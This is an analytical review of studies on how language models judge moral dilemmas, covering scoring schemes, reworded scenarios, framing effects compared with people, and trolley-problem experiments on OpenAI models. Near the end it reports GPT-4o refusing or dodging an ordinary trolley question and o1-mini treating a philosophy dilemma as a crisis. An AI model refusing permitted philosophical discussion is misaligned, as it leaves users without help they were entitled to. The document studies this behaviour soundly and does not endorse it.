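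The original score therefore measures how much of a philosopher's specific analysis a model reproduces without being told what to cover, while the higher scores measure whether the model knows the relevant considerations and mentions them in general terms. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has some reason to care about the original score, since a consideration that the model knows but never mentions will not help them.

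The original score is still hard to interpret because nobody marked philosophers' analyses the same way. Zhu and Lazar point out that 60% conformity with a human marking scheme could be worse than, equal to or better than what humans achieve. Two good philosophers writing about the thieving brother would probably also leave out some of each other's points.

The rewritten criteria barely distinguish Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from GPT-5.4, with scores of 89.0% and 89.9%. Zhu and Lazar suggest that even small models pick up the necessary moral knowledge in their first stage of training. The general criteria may also be so easy to meet that they no longer separate a good analysis from a mediocre one. The original criteria did not separate these two models either, with scores of 69.7% and 70.2%, so there is reason to doubt that either version measures the quality of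 reasoning very well.

Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' marking schemes contained more than twice as many unique considerations as the philosophers' did (5,748 compared with 2,542, counted over 11 models and 100 dilemmas). But about 80% of the surplus falls under two headings, "practical wisdom or framing" and "epistemic humility", which cover advice on how to discuss a dilemma, such as presenting both sides fairly, admitting uncertainty and suggesting practical steps. Zhu and Lazar accept that philosophers may dispute whether such advice counts as a moral consideration. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences than the models did (917 compared with 878).

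They also limit their conclusion, noting that marking schemes of this type cannot show whether a recommendation follows from the weighing that precedes it. They add that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons, which is what Haas and colleagues mean by competence.

### Reconstructing known arguments

Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tried to separate reasoning from values by testing models' ability to follow an argument, whether or not their own answers agree with its conclusion. They took arguments from three Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy articles, on consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. They then gave a model either an argument's premises or its conclusion and asked for the other.

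They scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's statements that are correct, and recall R, the share of the correct statements that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Twelve models scored only 0.39 to 0.51 on this test, partly because of how the score is calculated. If an argument has one conclusion and a model lists four, including the correct one, its recall is 1 but its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Models often listed three to six conclusions. The automatic judge also gave no credit when a model split a conclusion such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves.

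Kierans and colleagues then changed the instructions for five newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to look for raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Each model scored between 0.65 and 0.68 with the instructions that suited it best. Those scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best instructions for each model after seeing the results. When they used one improved set of instructions for all five, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58. As with *MoReBench*, a good part of the apparent failure came from a mismatch between the scoring criteria and how the models interpreted the task.

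Kierans and colleagues also removed the passage that contained the argument and left only the premises, in some versions with the name of the theory. Scores for finding the conclusion barely fell and often rose, by 0.13 to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kierans and colleagues think the models reconstructed these well-known arguments from their training. A capable reasoner may also be able to work out a conclusion from the premises alone, so the result does not prove that the models relied on memory. But it does mean that success on famous arguments is poor evidence that a model could follow an unfamiliar one.

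### Familiar sentences with new meanings

If a model's verdict on a familiar case comes from its memory of similar text, changing a word or two should barely affect the verdict, even if the change reverses the moral meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) tested this prediction in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of 464 moral scenarios. Schröder and colleagues wrote second versions of 30 of those scenarios that used nearly the same words but meant something different.

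They asked 374 people to rate either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They gave both sets to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's answers in psychological experiments. Here are four of the scenarios, with average ratings before and after the change:

| Scenario and change | People | GPT-4o mini |
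|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.9 → +0.5 | −3.9 → −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.6 → −1.4 | +3.9 → +3.8 |
| Taking a shortcut → running on the course to win a marathon | −2.5 → +1.2 | −3.8 → −3.9 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.8 → +1.2 | −4.0 → −1.6 |

GPT-4o mini gave running in a marathon in order to win close to the most unethical rating on the scale. No plausible moral view supports this rating, and the model most likely gave it because the sentence still resembled one about cheating.

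Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new versions. People changed their ratings by 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.4 for GPT-4o mini, 0.8 for GPT-3.5 and about 1.2 for Llama and Centaur. The models' answers were too stable in this experiment, and a researcher who measured only how often they changed would have found GPT-4o mini the most reliable of the four.

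Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. The original scenarios came from published studies, so the models may well have been trained on them or on sentences like them. The results could mean that the models memorised verdicts on these scenarios, or that they are insensitive to small changes in any sentence, familiar or not. Researchers could tell the two apart by writing new pairs of sentences that differ in one important word. If a model still rates both sentences in a pair alike, a memorised verdict cannot be the reason.

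Some of the new versions are also very odd, such as one in which someone rescues a tree from an injured kitten. A model might treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although the instructions said that surprising words were not errors. People are not a perfect standard either, since they still rated lashing a pony with a blade of grass at −1.1.

The four models are old, and two of them were small or cheap even for their time. Current models may detect most of these changes. But the problem for the earlier study remains, because all four models matched people almost perfectly on the familiar scenarios, including those that then failed to distinguish cheating in a race from running it. We would expect a close match on familiar material from a competent model, but also from one that mainly recognises the sentences.

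### Does competence add anything testable?

A sceptic may accept all these results and still object to talk of competence or "genuine understanding", because researchers can observe what a model writes but not whether it understands. If two models gave the same answers to every question anyone could ask, it would seem pointless to say that only one of them understood morality. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, goes partway towards this view. Older criteria for artificial moral agents often assumed that people could inspect how a system works, which they cannot do with language models. Brophy therefore calls those criteria obsolete in practice and proposes ten functional ones, including context sensitivity.

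Defenders of the distinction can reply that nobody ever asks a model every question. Researchers test it on some cases and then rely on it in others, and claims about competence are claims about those other cases. Snoswell and colleagues similarly consider a justification valuable only if the same considerations would bind the speaker in similar situations. If a model condemns the nurse because the neighbour did not consent, researchers can predict that it will object less when the neighbour asked her to look, and that it will object to a bank clerk who reads a customer's statements out of curiosity. They cannot safely predict either if the model condemns her because the story sounds like a scandal.

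A few new cases in which familiar wording suggests the wrong verdict can distinguish a model that responds to consent from one that responds to the wording. Suppose the first model gives the appropriate verdict in 90% of cases, old or new, and the second does so in 90% of familiar cases but only 30% of these new ones. A correct answer to a familiar case is equally likely from either model, so even a thousand of them would not help to tell the two apart. Each correct answer to a new case is three times as likely from the first model, so four in a row, if the cases are independent, favour it by 81 to 1.

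The sceptic can answer that "competence" is then only a name for good performance over a wider range of cases. Schwitzgebel's superficialism would allow something close to this, if the range included much more than verdicts. Defenders can agree without giving up much, because they mainly object to researchers who test a narrow range and claim to have found a general ability. They can add that two models with equally good verdicts might still produce them differently. Researchers could in principle test that too, by applying Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use to each model's internal information about consent.

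The objection is more successful against a stronger notion of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a kind of competence that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and holds that current models lack it. Correct verdicts on new cases would show that a model takes account of the neighbour's consent, but not that it cares about the neighbour. Anyone who thinks competence requires such concern needs to explain what evidence would count for or against it.

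## Does a changed answer show instability or sensitivity to reasons?

A good judge changes a verdict when, and only when, the case changes in a morally relevant way. GPT-4o mini's answer was too stable when it condemned running a marathon as harshly as taking a shortcut. Researchers therefore can't interpret a changed answer until they know whether it should have changed.

In an invented case, a woman sells her late father's piano without telling her brother. If he had told her a week earlier that he didn't want it, the sale would be much easier to defend. Changing the piano's color from black to brown should not affect the verdict. Researchers could make 100 edits to cases like this one, 50 that should reverse the verdict and 50 that should leave it the same, and test three models on them.

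| Model | Verdicts changed by relevant edits | Verdicts changed by irrelevant edits | Overall flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 42% |
| B | 21 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 42% |
| C | 2 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 42% |

The overall flip rate is the same for all three models, but only Model A responds mainly to what matters. A changed verdict by itself is therefore not evidence for or against a moral framework. The difference in flip rate between the two kinds of edit is more informative (76 percentage points for A, 0 for B and −76 for C), provided that the verdicts also move in the right direction. For example, a model that condemned the sale more harshly because the brother had agreed to it would be responding to consent, but in the wrong direction.

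Moral theories disagree about which changes are morally relevant. A strict utilitarian thinks it makes no difference in itself whether you rescue your sister or a stranger, but most other people think it does. Researchers can avoid the dispute by using changes that nearly everyone classifies the same way, or they can say in advance which theory they are testing for.

Some details are evidence about what happened without changing it. If the woman adds that all her relatives think she behaved badly, the sale is the same, but the relatives may know something she left out. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that she acted wrongly, and that the relatives would disapprove in 60% of cases where she did and in 30% of cases where she did not. Learning that they disapprove should raise the reader's probability that she acted wrongly to 67%, so a changed verdict could be rational.

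### Everyday conflicts in different versions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared several kinds of change in their study of 2,939 Reddit conflicts. They had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write the altered versions, which fall into three groups:

- **Surface edits** removed a minor sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one.
- **Point-of-view edits** retold the conflict in the third person, or in the first person without Reddit's vocabulary.
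- **Persuasion cues** were sentences in which the narrator expressed guilt, claimed to be in the right, reported what others thought, or said that someone had behaved this way before.

They also varied how they asked for the verdict on a smaller sample. They asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, moved the instructions into the system prompt, or sent the post without instructions. In the last case the model replied freely, and another model sorted the replies into verdicts. The table shows how often the verdict changed.

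| Model | Same prompt repeated | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Explanation first | Instructions moved | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21% | 39% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13% | 11% | 53% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27% | 19% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30% | 21% | 69% |
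| Average | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% | 55.0% |

Surface edits had only a small effect beyond noise, and the effect was clearest in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the prompt stayed the same but the least consistent when the instructions moved. Good test–retest reliability therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will give the same verdict when researchers ask slightly differently.

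Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the structure of the task, which they call "moral scaffolding", influences verdicts more than any of their changes to the story. The figures in the last three columns probably exaggerate this. They come from only 100 unaltered posts per model, chosen so that GPT-4.1's four main verdicts were equally common. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, and these verdicts were by far the most stable. The sample therefore has an unusually large share of posts whose verdicts change easily, and its noise floor is probably higher too. But the sampling is unlikely to explain why moving the instructions and slightly shortening them changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts.

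Many of the changes were also substantial. Of the verdicts that changed after an edit to the story, 58% switched between assigning the narrator at least some of the blame and assigning none. Verdicts changed most often where the model's answers to the repeated original prompt showed that it was already uncertain.

### What the edits told the models

The point-of-view result is not clear evidence of instability, because Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the question along with the story. Retelling a conflict should not change who was at fault, but they asked who was at fault only for the retold versions, with labels such as "At_Fault". For the original posts, they asked whether the narrator was "the asshole" and offered Reddit's own labels. Someone can be at fault for forgetting a friend's birthday without being an asshole, so a model could consistently answer the two questions differently.

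The first-person retelling keeps the narrator as "I" and mainly removes the Reddit vocabulary. It changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Much of the apparent effect of point of view could therefore come from the new question and labels, and the switch to a third-person narrator may have added only about 6 percentage points. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also acknowledge that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are, which may matter morally.

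The persuasion cues are harder to classify because many of them contain evidence. For example, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" suggests a bad habit. The cue with the largest effect, a report that other people blamed the narrator, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and a sensible reader might respond to it in the same way.

When the narrator claimed to have done nothing wrong, the share of verdicts against the narrator rose by 1.9 points. The share would have fallen if the models had simply sided with the user. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. Gemini's deletions may also explain the rise, because it was told to remove anything that contradicted the new sentence. In one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up", and a narrator who shows no remorse may well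 deserve less sympathy.

One of their examples shows how hard it can be to tell whether a change of verdict is justified. A man's girlfriend often has severe anxiety after caffeine. When she asks him for Earl Grey, he asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, which upsets her. Three of the four models blamed nobody. Gemini then replaced his closing question about whether he had been wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. He did the same thing in both versions, so a verdict on that act alone should not have changed. But he seems less willing to consider her view in the second version, which matters if the verdict also covers his attitude.

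Some edits may also have changed more than intended. Two people checked 100 of the altered texts and agreed that the central conflict was intact in all of them. One found unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, but they agreed on which texts had such changes no more often than chance would predict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor, such as a shift in tone. But in a study of small edits, a shift in tone could be enough to change a borderline verdict.

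### Verdicts in free text

The 55% flip rate for free text depends on how well the sorting worked. When two people sorted a sample of the replies into five verdicts, they agreed on 66.1% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for lucky agreement:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate that chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Here it was 0.57, which is moderate. The model that did the sorting agreed with the two people on only 48% and 56% of the replies they checked. This sample deliberately included many ambiguous replies, so the error rate is probably lower overall, but sorting errors must account for some of the 55%.

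The two people agreed much more often, in 88.7% of cases, on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. In the full protocol sample, 775 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to not blaming the narrator, and only 100 changed the other way. About half of the original verdicts blamed the narrator, so random sorting errors would have produced similar numbers in both directions. The models were evidently more lenient in free text.

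Even so, the two protocols set different tasks. In free text, nobody told the model to act as a judge, and about a fifth of its replies to the unaltered posts gave advice or sympathy without a verdict. Similarly, a person might comfort a friend after an argument but say the friend was in the wrong if asked to judge it. That person could still have a view about who was to blame, even though their forced-choice verdict would be a poor guide to what they tell the friend.

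### Reasoning before the verdict

If the models' verdicts depended on the protocol because they answered too quickly, reasoning first should make the verdicts more consistent. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this with models that write out their reasoning before answering, using the three protocols that required a labelled verdict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three for 69.2% of the texts with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3, did so for 61.3%, compared with 58.6% for V3. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 78.4% and GPT-4.1 reached 58.9%, but these two models differ in other ways, so reasoning may not be the cause.

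The models often re-examined their first impression in the reasoning text. When they did so under all three protocols, the verdicts agreed in 37.9% of cases, compared with 76.2% when they never did. Different models tended to re-examine the same conflicts, so difficult conflicts probably led to both the re-examination and the disagreement, rather than re-examination causing the disagreement.

All of these reasoning models are now old. Reasoning may do more to stabilize the answers of current models, since Won and colleagues found less position bias in two newer models with reasoning and direct access. But position bias is only one kind of instability, and settling the matter would require a similar test of where the instructions are placed.

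### Adding reasons to a dilemma

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, approached the problem from the other side and studied changes that may well deserve a different verdict. They started with ambiguous scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues in which exactly one of the two actions breaks a common moral rule, such as "Do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped a group of hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The researchers used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each scenario:

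- The **consequentialist** variation points out a benefit of breaking the rule. Killing the leader could also prevent further crimes.
- The **emotional** variation describes suffering vividly. A recording contains the hostages' terrified screams.
- The **relational** variation brings in someone close. The hostages are now "your family".

The final set had 302 base scenarios and 585 variations. In November 2025, Sauter and Schirmer ran it on 22 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They asked each question 60 times and averaged over templates and orders, as Scherrer and colleagues had.

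In nearly all the models, the variations made breaking the rule more likely, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, consequentialist variations had the largest effect. GPT-5.1 shifted less than most, by 5.3 points for consequences, 3.7 for emotion and 4.7 for relationships. Letting it reason first changed these figures by no more than 1.5 points.

The shifts look like more than noise. If a variation only made the models less certain, it would pull their answers towards 50%, and a model that already broke the rule half the time would stay there. But the lines Sauter and Schirmer fitted to their results imply that such a model would break it between 54% and 61% of the time. The emotional and consequentialist variations also often reversed the choices of GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, which were rarely close to 50% on the base scenarios.

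### Are the moral facts the same?

Sauter and Schirmer say that their variations preserve the physical consequences of the base scenario. This is hard to accept for the consequentialist variation of the hostage case, in which killing the leader also prevents further crimes. Under almost any moral theory, this added benefit counts in favour of killing the leader, so a previously undecided judge should become more willing to do it.

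The emotional variation adds less information, since anyone would expect kidnapped people to be terrified. A reader might still learn from the screams that the hostages are alive and in immediate danger. If the reader had already taken their terror into account, a large shift in the answer would be harder to justify.

The relational variation changes who will die if the rule stands. A strict utilitarian should give the same verdict for strangers and family, but someone who believes in special duties to relatives should not. A changed verdict can therefore be a mistake under one theory and correct under another, so the variation is useful for comparing theories but unsuitable as a general test of whether a model judges well.

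The design has two further gaps. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not include morally irrelevant edits as a control. Adding a sentence about the weather, for example, might also have shifted some answers. The consequentialist and emotional variations were 10 to 12 words longer than the base scenarios on average, so length might explain some of the shifts they produced. Length is unlikely to explain the relational shift, because those variations were only about one or two words longer.

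The other gap is that all three variations favour breaking the rule. A model that approves of breaking it more often might be responding to the reasons given, or to the story becoming more dramatic. To tell which, researchers could add reasons against breaking it, for example that the gang will kill another hostage in revenge if its leader dies. A model that responds to reasons should then be less likely to approve of killing him.

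### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on reasons

Two people can agree that the leader should die, one because of the hostages and the other because of the gang's future victims. If the gang were about to disband anyway, only the second person would have a reason to reconsider. Similarly, a model could match people's verdicts on the base scenarios but differ from them when the details change.

Sauter and Schirmer looked for this by giving 20 of the scenarios to 132 people, mostly young and European. They showed each person one version of each scenario and told them to follow their gut feeling. People chose to break the rule 57% of the time in the base version, 65% in the consequentialist version, 67% in the emotional version and 69% in the relational version. People seemed to respond most to relationships, while most of the models responded most to consequences. The human ranking is uncertain,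 though, because the estimates for the three changed versions have wide, overlapping margins of error.

Agreement on the base scenarios did not reliably go with similar shifts:

| Model | Agreement on base scenarios | Correlation of shifts: consequences | Emotion | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
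| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes 2.5, a small open-source model, agreed with people on only 7 of the 20 base scenarios, but its shifts in response to consequences and emotion were closer to people's than GPT-4o mini's were. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that a model may agree with people's basic verdicts without being influenced by the same factors.

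This is very plausible, but the survey was too small to measure it well. Only about 33 people saw each version of a scenario, so the estimated human shift in a single scenario has a standard error of around 11 percentage points. Human shifts in response to consequences varied by about that much across the 20 scenarios, so most of the variation could be chance. Even a model that responded to consequences exactly as the wider population does might show a correlation near zero with this sample. GPT-5.1's low correlations are therefore weak evidence that it responds to different considerations than people do.

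The individual answers suggest more specific differences between people and models. When a scenario contained a direct order, such as a military command to stand down while civilians were in danger, the variations changed people's answers a great deal and the models' answers hardly at all. In a scenario about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed some models' choices, while people's answers changed less. Larger surveys could check whether these differences are general.

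### How much people's moral judgments move

People also change their moral judgments when nothing relevant has changed. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. With this wording, 72% of people chose the certain option. Only 22% chose it when it was described as 400 people dying, which is the same outcome.

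*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this type with 49,564 participants. It measured the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between the average answers to the two versions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. In experiments that gave the two versions to different people, d was 0.50. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for journals being more likely to publish studies that find large effects. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.22 means that the average person who reads one version gives a higher rating than 59% of those who read the other, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

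The order of the questions also affects people's answers, even those of experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and other people. They repeated the test in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was always to flip a switch that sends it towards one person on a side track. The other was either to push someone into its path or to drop someone there through a trapdoor. The table gives the average ratings for all participants on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

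| Act | Rating when it came first | Rating when it came second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop someone | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push someone | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The same participants answered versions of the disease problem. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the risky option when the first problem was worded in terms of deaths, compared with 32% when it was worded in terms of lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who called themselves experts on the relevant problems, or among participants who had to wait and consider other ways of describing the case. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers' judgments.

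The evidence about general principles is less consistent. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected whether philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. With one order, 62% endorsed it, and with the other, 46% did. In the later study, the figures were 59% and 62%, which do not clearly differ. The order of the cases may affect judgments about those cases more reliably than the principles people accept.

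People also vary in their moral judgments when they answer the same question twice. *How stable are moral judgments* (2022) reports a study in which people judged the same sacrificial dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.66. People changed their rating at least slightly 49% of the time, and in 14% of cases they moved from accepting a judgment to not accepting it, or the reverse. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) found that such changes could not easily be explained by people changing their minds in light of reasons.

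People's moral judgments also vary with the elicitation protocol. In *Moral preference reversals*, people rated directly killing one person to save many as worse than indirectly killing one to save a few when they judged each act separately. The ranking reversed when they judged the two together. Tobia and colleagues found that people judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine themselves or someone else performing it, and that philosophers show the opposite bias from other people.

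### Comparing people with models

The human and machine figures are hard to compare directly. Most framing experiments on people give each version to a different group, which shows how far the average moves but not how many individuals would change their answer. Suppose 60% of one group approve of an act, and 40% of another group approve when the wording changes. If everyone had read both versions, anywhere from 20% to 100% of them might have changed their answer, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make this criticism of earlier work and test the same people on both versions. But people may remember the first version when they read the second. Researchers can avoid this problem with language models by presenting each version in a new conversation.

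Philosophers also dispute whether the versions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will survive, and "400 people will die" could mean that at least 400 will die. On this reading, the certain option is better in the first version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect whether a problem comes first or second. The effect was weaker when the problem came second, after participants had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. A similar dispute concerns whether a retold Reddit post still describes the same conflict.

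### Would equal standards deny people a moral framework?

If a language model has no moral framework because its answers shift with irrelevant changes, the same seems to be true of the philosophers who changed their choices with the wording of the disease problem. Few people would accept that conclusion about philosophers who have defended a moral theory for decades. Defenders of the models can therefore argue that the standard is too strict and that some instability is compatible with having a framework.

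The argument is sound but limited. People can hold principles without applying them reliably. A doctor may sincerely believe in treating the sickest patients first and still favour a patient who complains loudly. The debate about human framing effects is mostly about reliability. The philosopher Joshua May argues that the effects are too small and too rare to undermine moral beliefs. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (2019), McDonald, Yin and colleagues dispute May's estimates and argue that the effects would be a problem even if those estimates were correct. In a later meta-analysis, McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral judgments need support from further reasoning before we should trust them, but not that people have no moral principles.

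The figures do not support the general claim that models are less stable than people. The wording of the disease problem shifted the philosophers' answers by 47 percentage points, far more than Sauter and Schirmer's variations shifted most models' answers, although the experiments used different cases and measures.

A better reply is that people and models are sensitive to different things. A description of deaths draws attention to loss, and an earlier case gives people a comparison for the next one. Participants who first judged someone for pushing a person to their death then judged flipping the switch more harshly. Of these participants, 45% gave the two acts the same rating, compared with 24% of those who judged the switch first. Some of them may have been trying to treat similar cases alike, which would be a response to a reason, even if the result depended on the order.

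Llama 2 reversed nearly all its Moral Machine preferences when letters replaced the "Case" labels, and GPT-4.1 changed many verdicts when its instructions were moved. Neither edit added information about the people in the story, so neither gave a moral reason for a different answer. These shifts are stronger evidence against attributing a verdict to a moral principle than shifts caused by emotional language would be, because emotional language describes something that could matter morally.

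Models and people differ here in degree, since people also have response biases and some models answer consistently when labels change. Some results don't show this difference. When a model becomes more willing to break a rule for a relative, its answer shifts as a person's would, so critics can't consistently call the shift instability in the model and loyalty in the person.

Holding models and people to the same standards doesn't show that a model has a moral framework either. We credit a philosopher with one mainly because of other evidence, such as years of applying the same principles to new problems and revising views after someone pointed out a conflict. We would need comparable evidence for a model. An experimenter could show a model two of its conflicting verdicts and ask whether the cases differ in any way that matters. The model should revise one verdict if the cases differ only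 in wording, but defend both if they differ in consent, even when the user suggests that it has been inconsistent. A model that revises its answer in both situations is probably just agreeing with the user.

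## Can a moral theory be read off the verdicts?

Even if a model changes its verdicts only for good reasons, it may be unclear which moral theory, if any, those verdicts follow. Researchers often try to find out by using trolley problems. A recent dispute about whether OpenAI's models have become more utilitarian shows how much can go wrong with this method.

### The trolley and the footbridge

The two dilemmas resemble the boxcar cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. In Philippa Foot's trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each sacrifice saves four lives on balance, so a utilitarian should approve of both. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even if they have the best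 results, for instance because they violate someone's rights. Researchers therefore usually count "yes" to the sacrifice as a utilitarian answer and "no" as a deontological one.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, gave both dilemmas to GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?", followed by instructions to answer only "Yes" or "No" and to give the number of people who would die. The researchers sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times.

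| Dilemma | Model | Yes | No | No clear answer | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 41.5% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 1.7% |
| Trolley | o1-mini | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0.0% | 89.0% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Footbridge | o1-mini | 40.1% | 19.4% | 7.4% | 33.1% |

Pfeffer and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's answers become more utilitarian as its capacity grows, which they call a "utilitarian turn". They connect this to the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that people's utilitarian judgments come from deliberate thought and their deontological ones from emotion. They suggest that models that are better at logic may also be more susceptible to moral arithmetic. They acknowledge that they tested only two dilemmas and did not vary the prompts.

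### The same dilemmas in other words

In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) repeated the experiment in March 2026. OpenAI had retired o1-mini by then, so Himmelreich tested two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which do not reason before answering. On the original trolley prompt, the reasoning models again answered "yes" much more often than GPT-4o.

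Himmelreich then ran four versions of each prompt 100 times per model. One was the original, one changed "Yes or No" to "No or Yes", one described the case instead of just naming it, and one phrased the question as whether the act was "morally permissible". The table shows how often each model answered "yes".

| Dilemma | Model | Original | Reversed order | Case described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
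| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14% | 14% | 100% | 99% |
| Trolley | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley | o3 | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o mini | 7% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| Footbridge | o3 | 5% | 6% | 43% | 9% |

On the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer in 69% of runs. When Himmelreich described the case or asked about permissibility, it always gave a clear answer, almost always "yes". Himmelreich concludes that the request for advice ("Should I?") triggered safety refusals, and that these, rather than a deontological commitment, explain GPT-4o's low rate of "yes" answers.

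The request for advice cannot have been the only trigger, because the version that describes the problem also includes the question "Should I pull the lever?" Naming the problem without describing it was not enough either, since the permissibility version also names it without a description. Some of GPT-4o's unclear replies were questions about which version of the trolley problem the user meant. The two successful prompts, as Himmelreich prints them, also omit the request for the number of deaths, which may have made a difference.

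Refusals also cannot explain why GPT-4o said "no" in 30.7% of Pfeffer and colleagues' runs. Counting every refusal and unclear answer as a "yes" would raise its "yes" rate to only 69%, compared with 99% for o1-mini. When Himmelreich asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97% of the time, but 59% of all its answers were "no". The wording therefore changed GPT-4o's verdicts as well as how often it gave one.

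### How to count a refusal

A refusal does not show which verdict the model would have given, though it may show what a company wants its chatbot to discuss. Pfeffer and colleagues think the refusals they recorded most likely came from restrictions on violent content. According to Himmelreich, o1-mini treated the footbridge dilemma as a real crisis in 28 replies and directed the user to mental health services. Those replies may be sensible as a precaution, but they are not deontological answers.

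Researchers also have to choose where to draw the line between a refusal and an unclear answer. Many of GPT-4o's replies began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma at length. In Himmelreich's repeat of the original trolley experiment, 137 of GPT-4o's 1,000 replies counted as refusals under Pfeffer and colleagues' definition, but 436 did under a stricter one. The numbers of "yes" and "no" answers were the same under both definitions.

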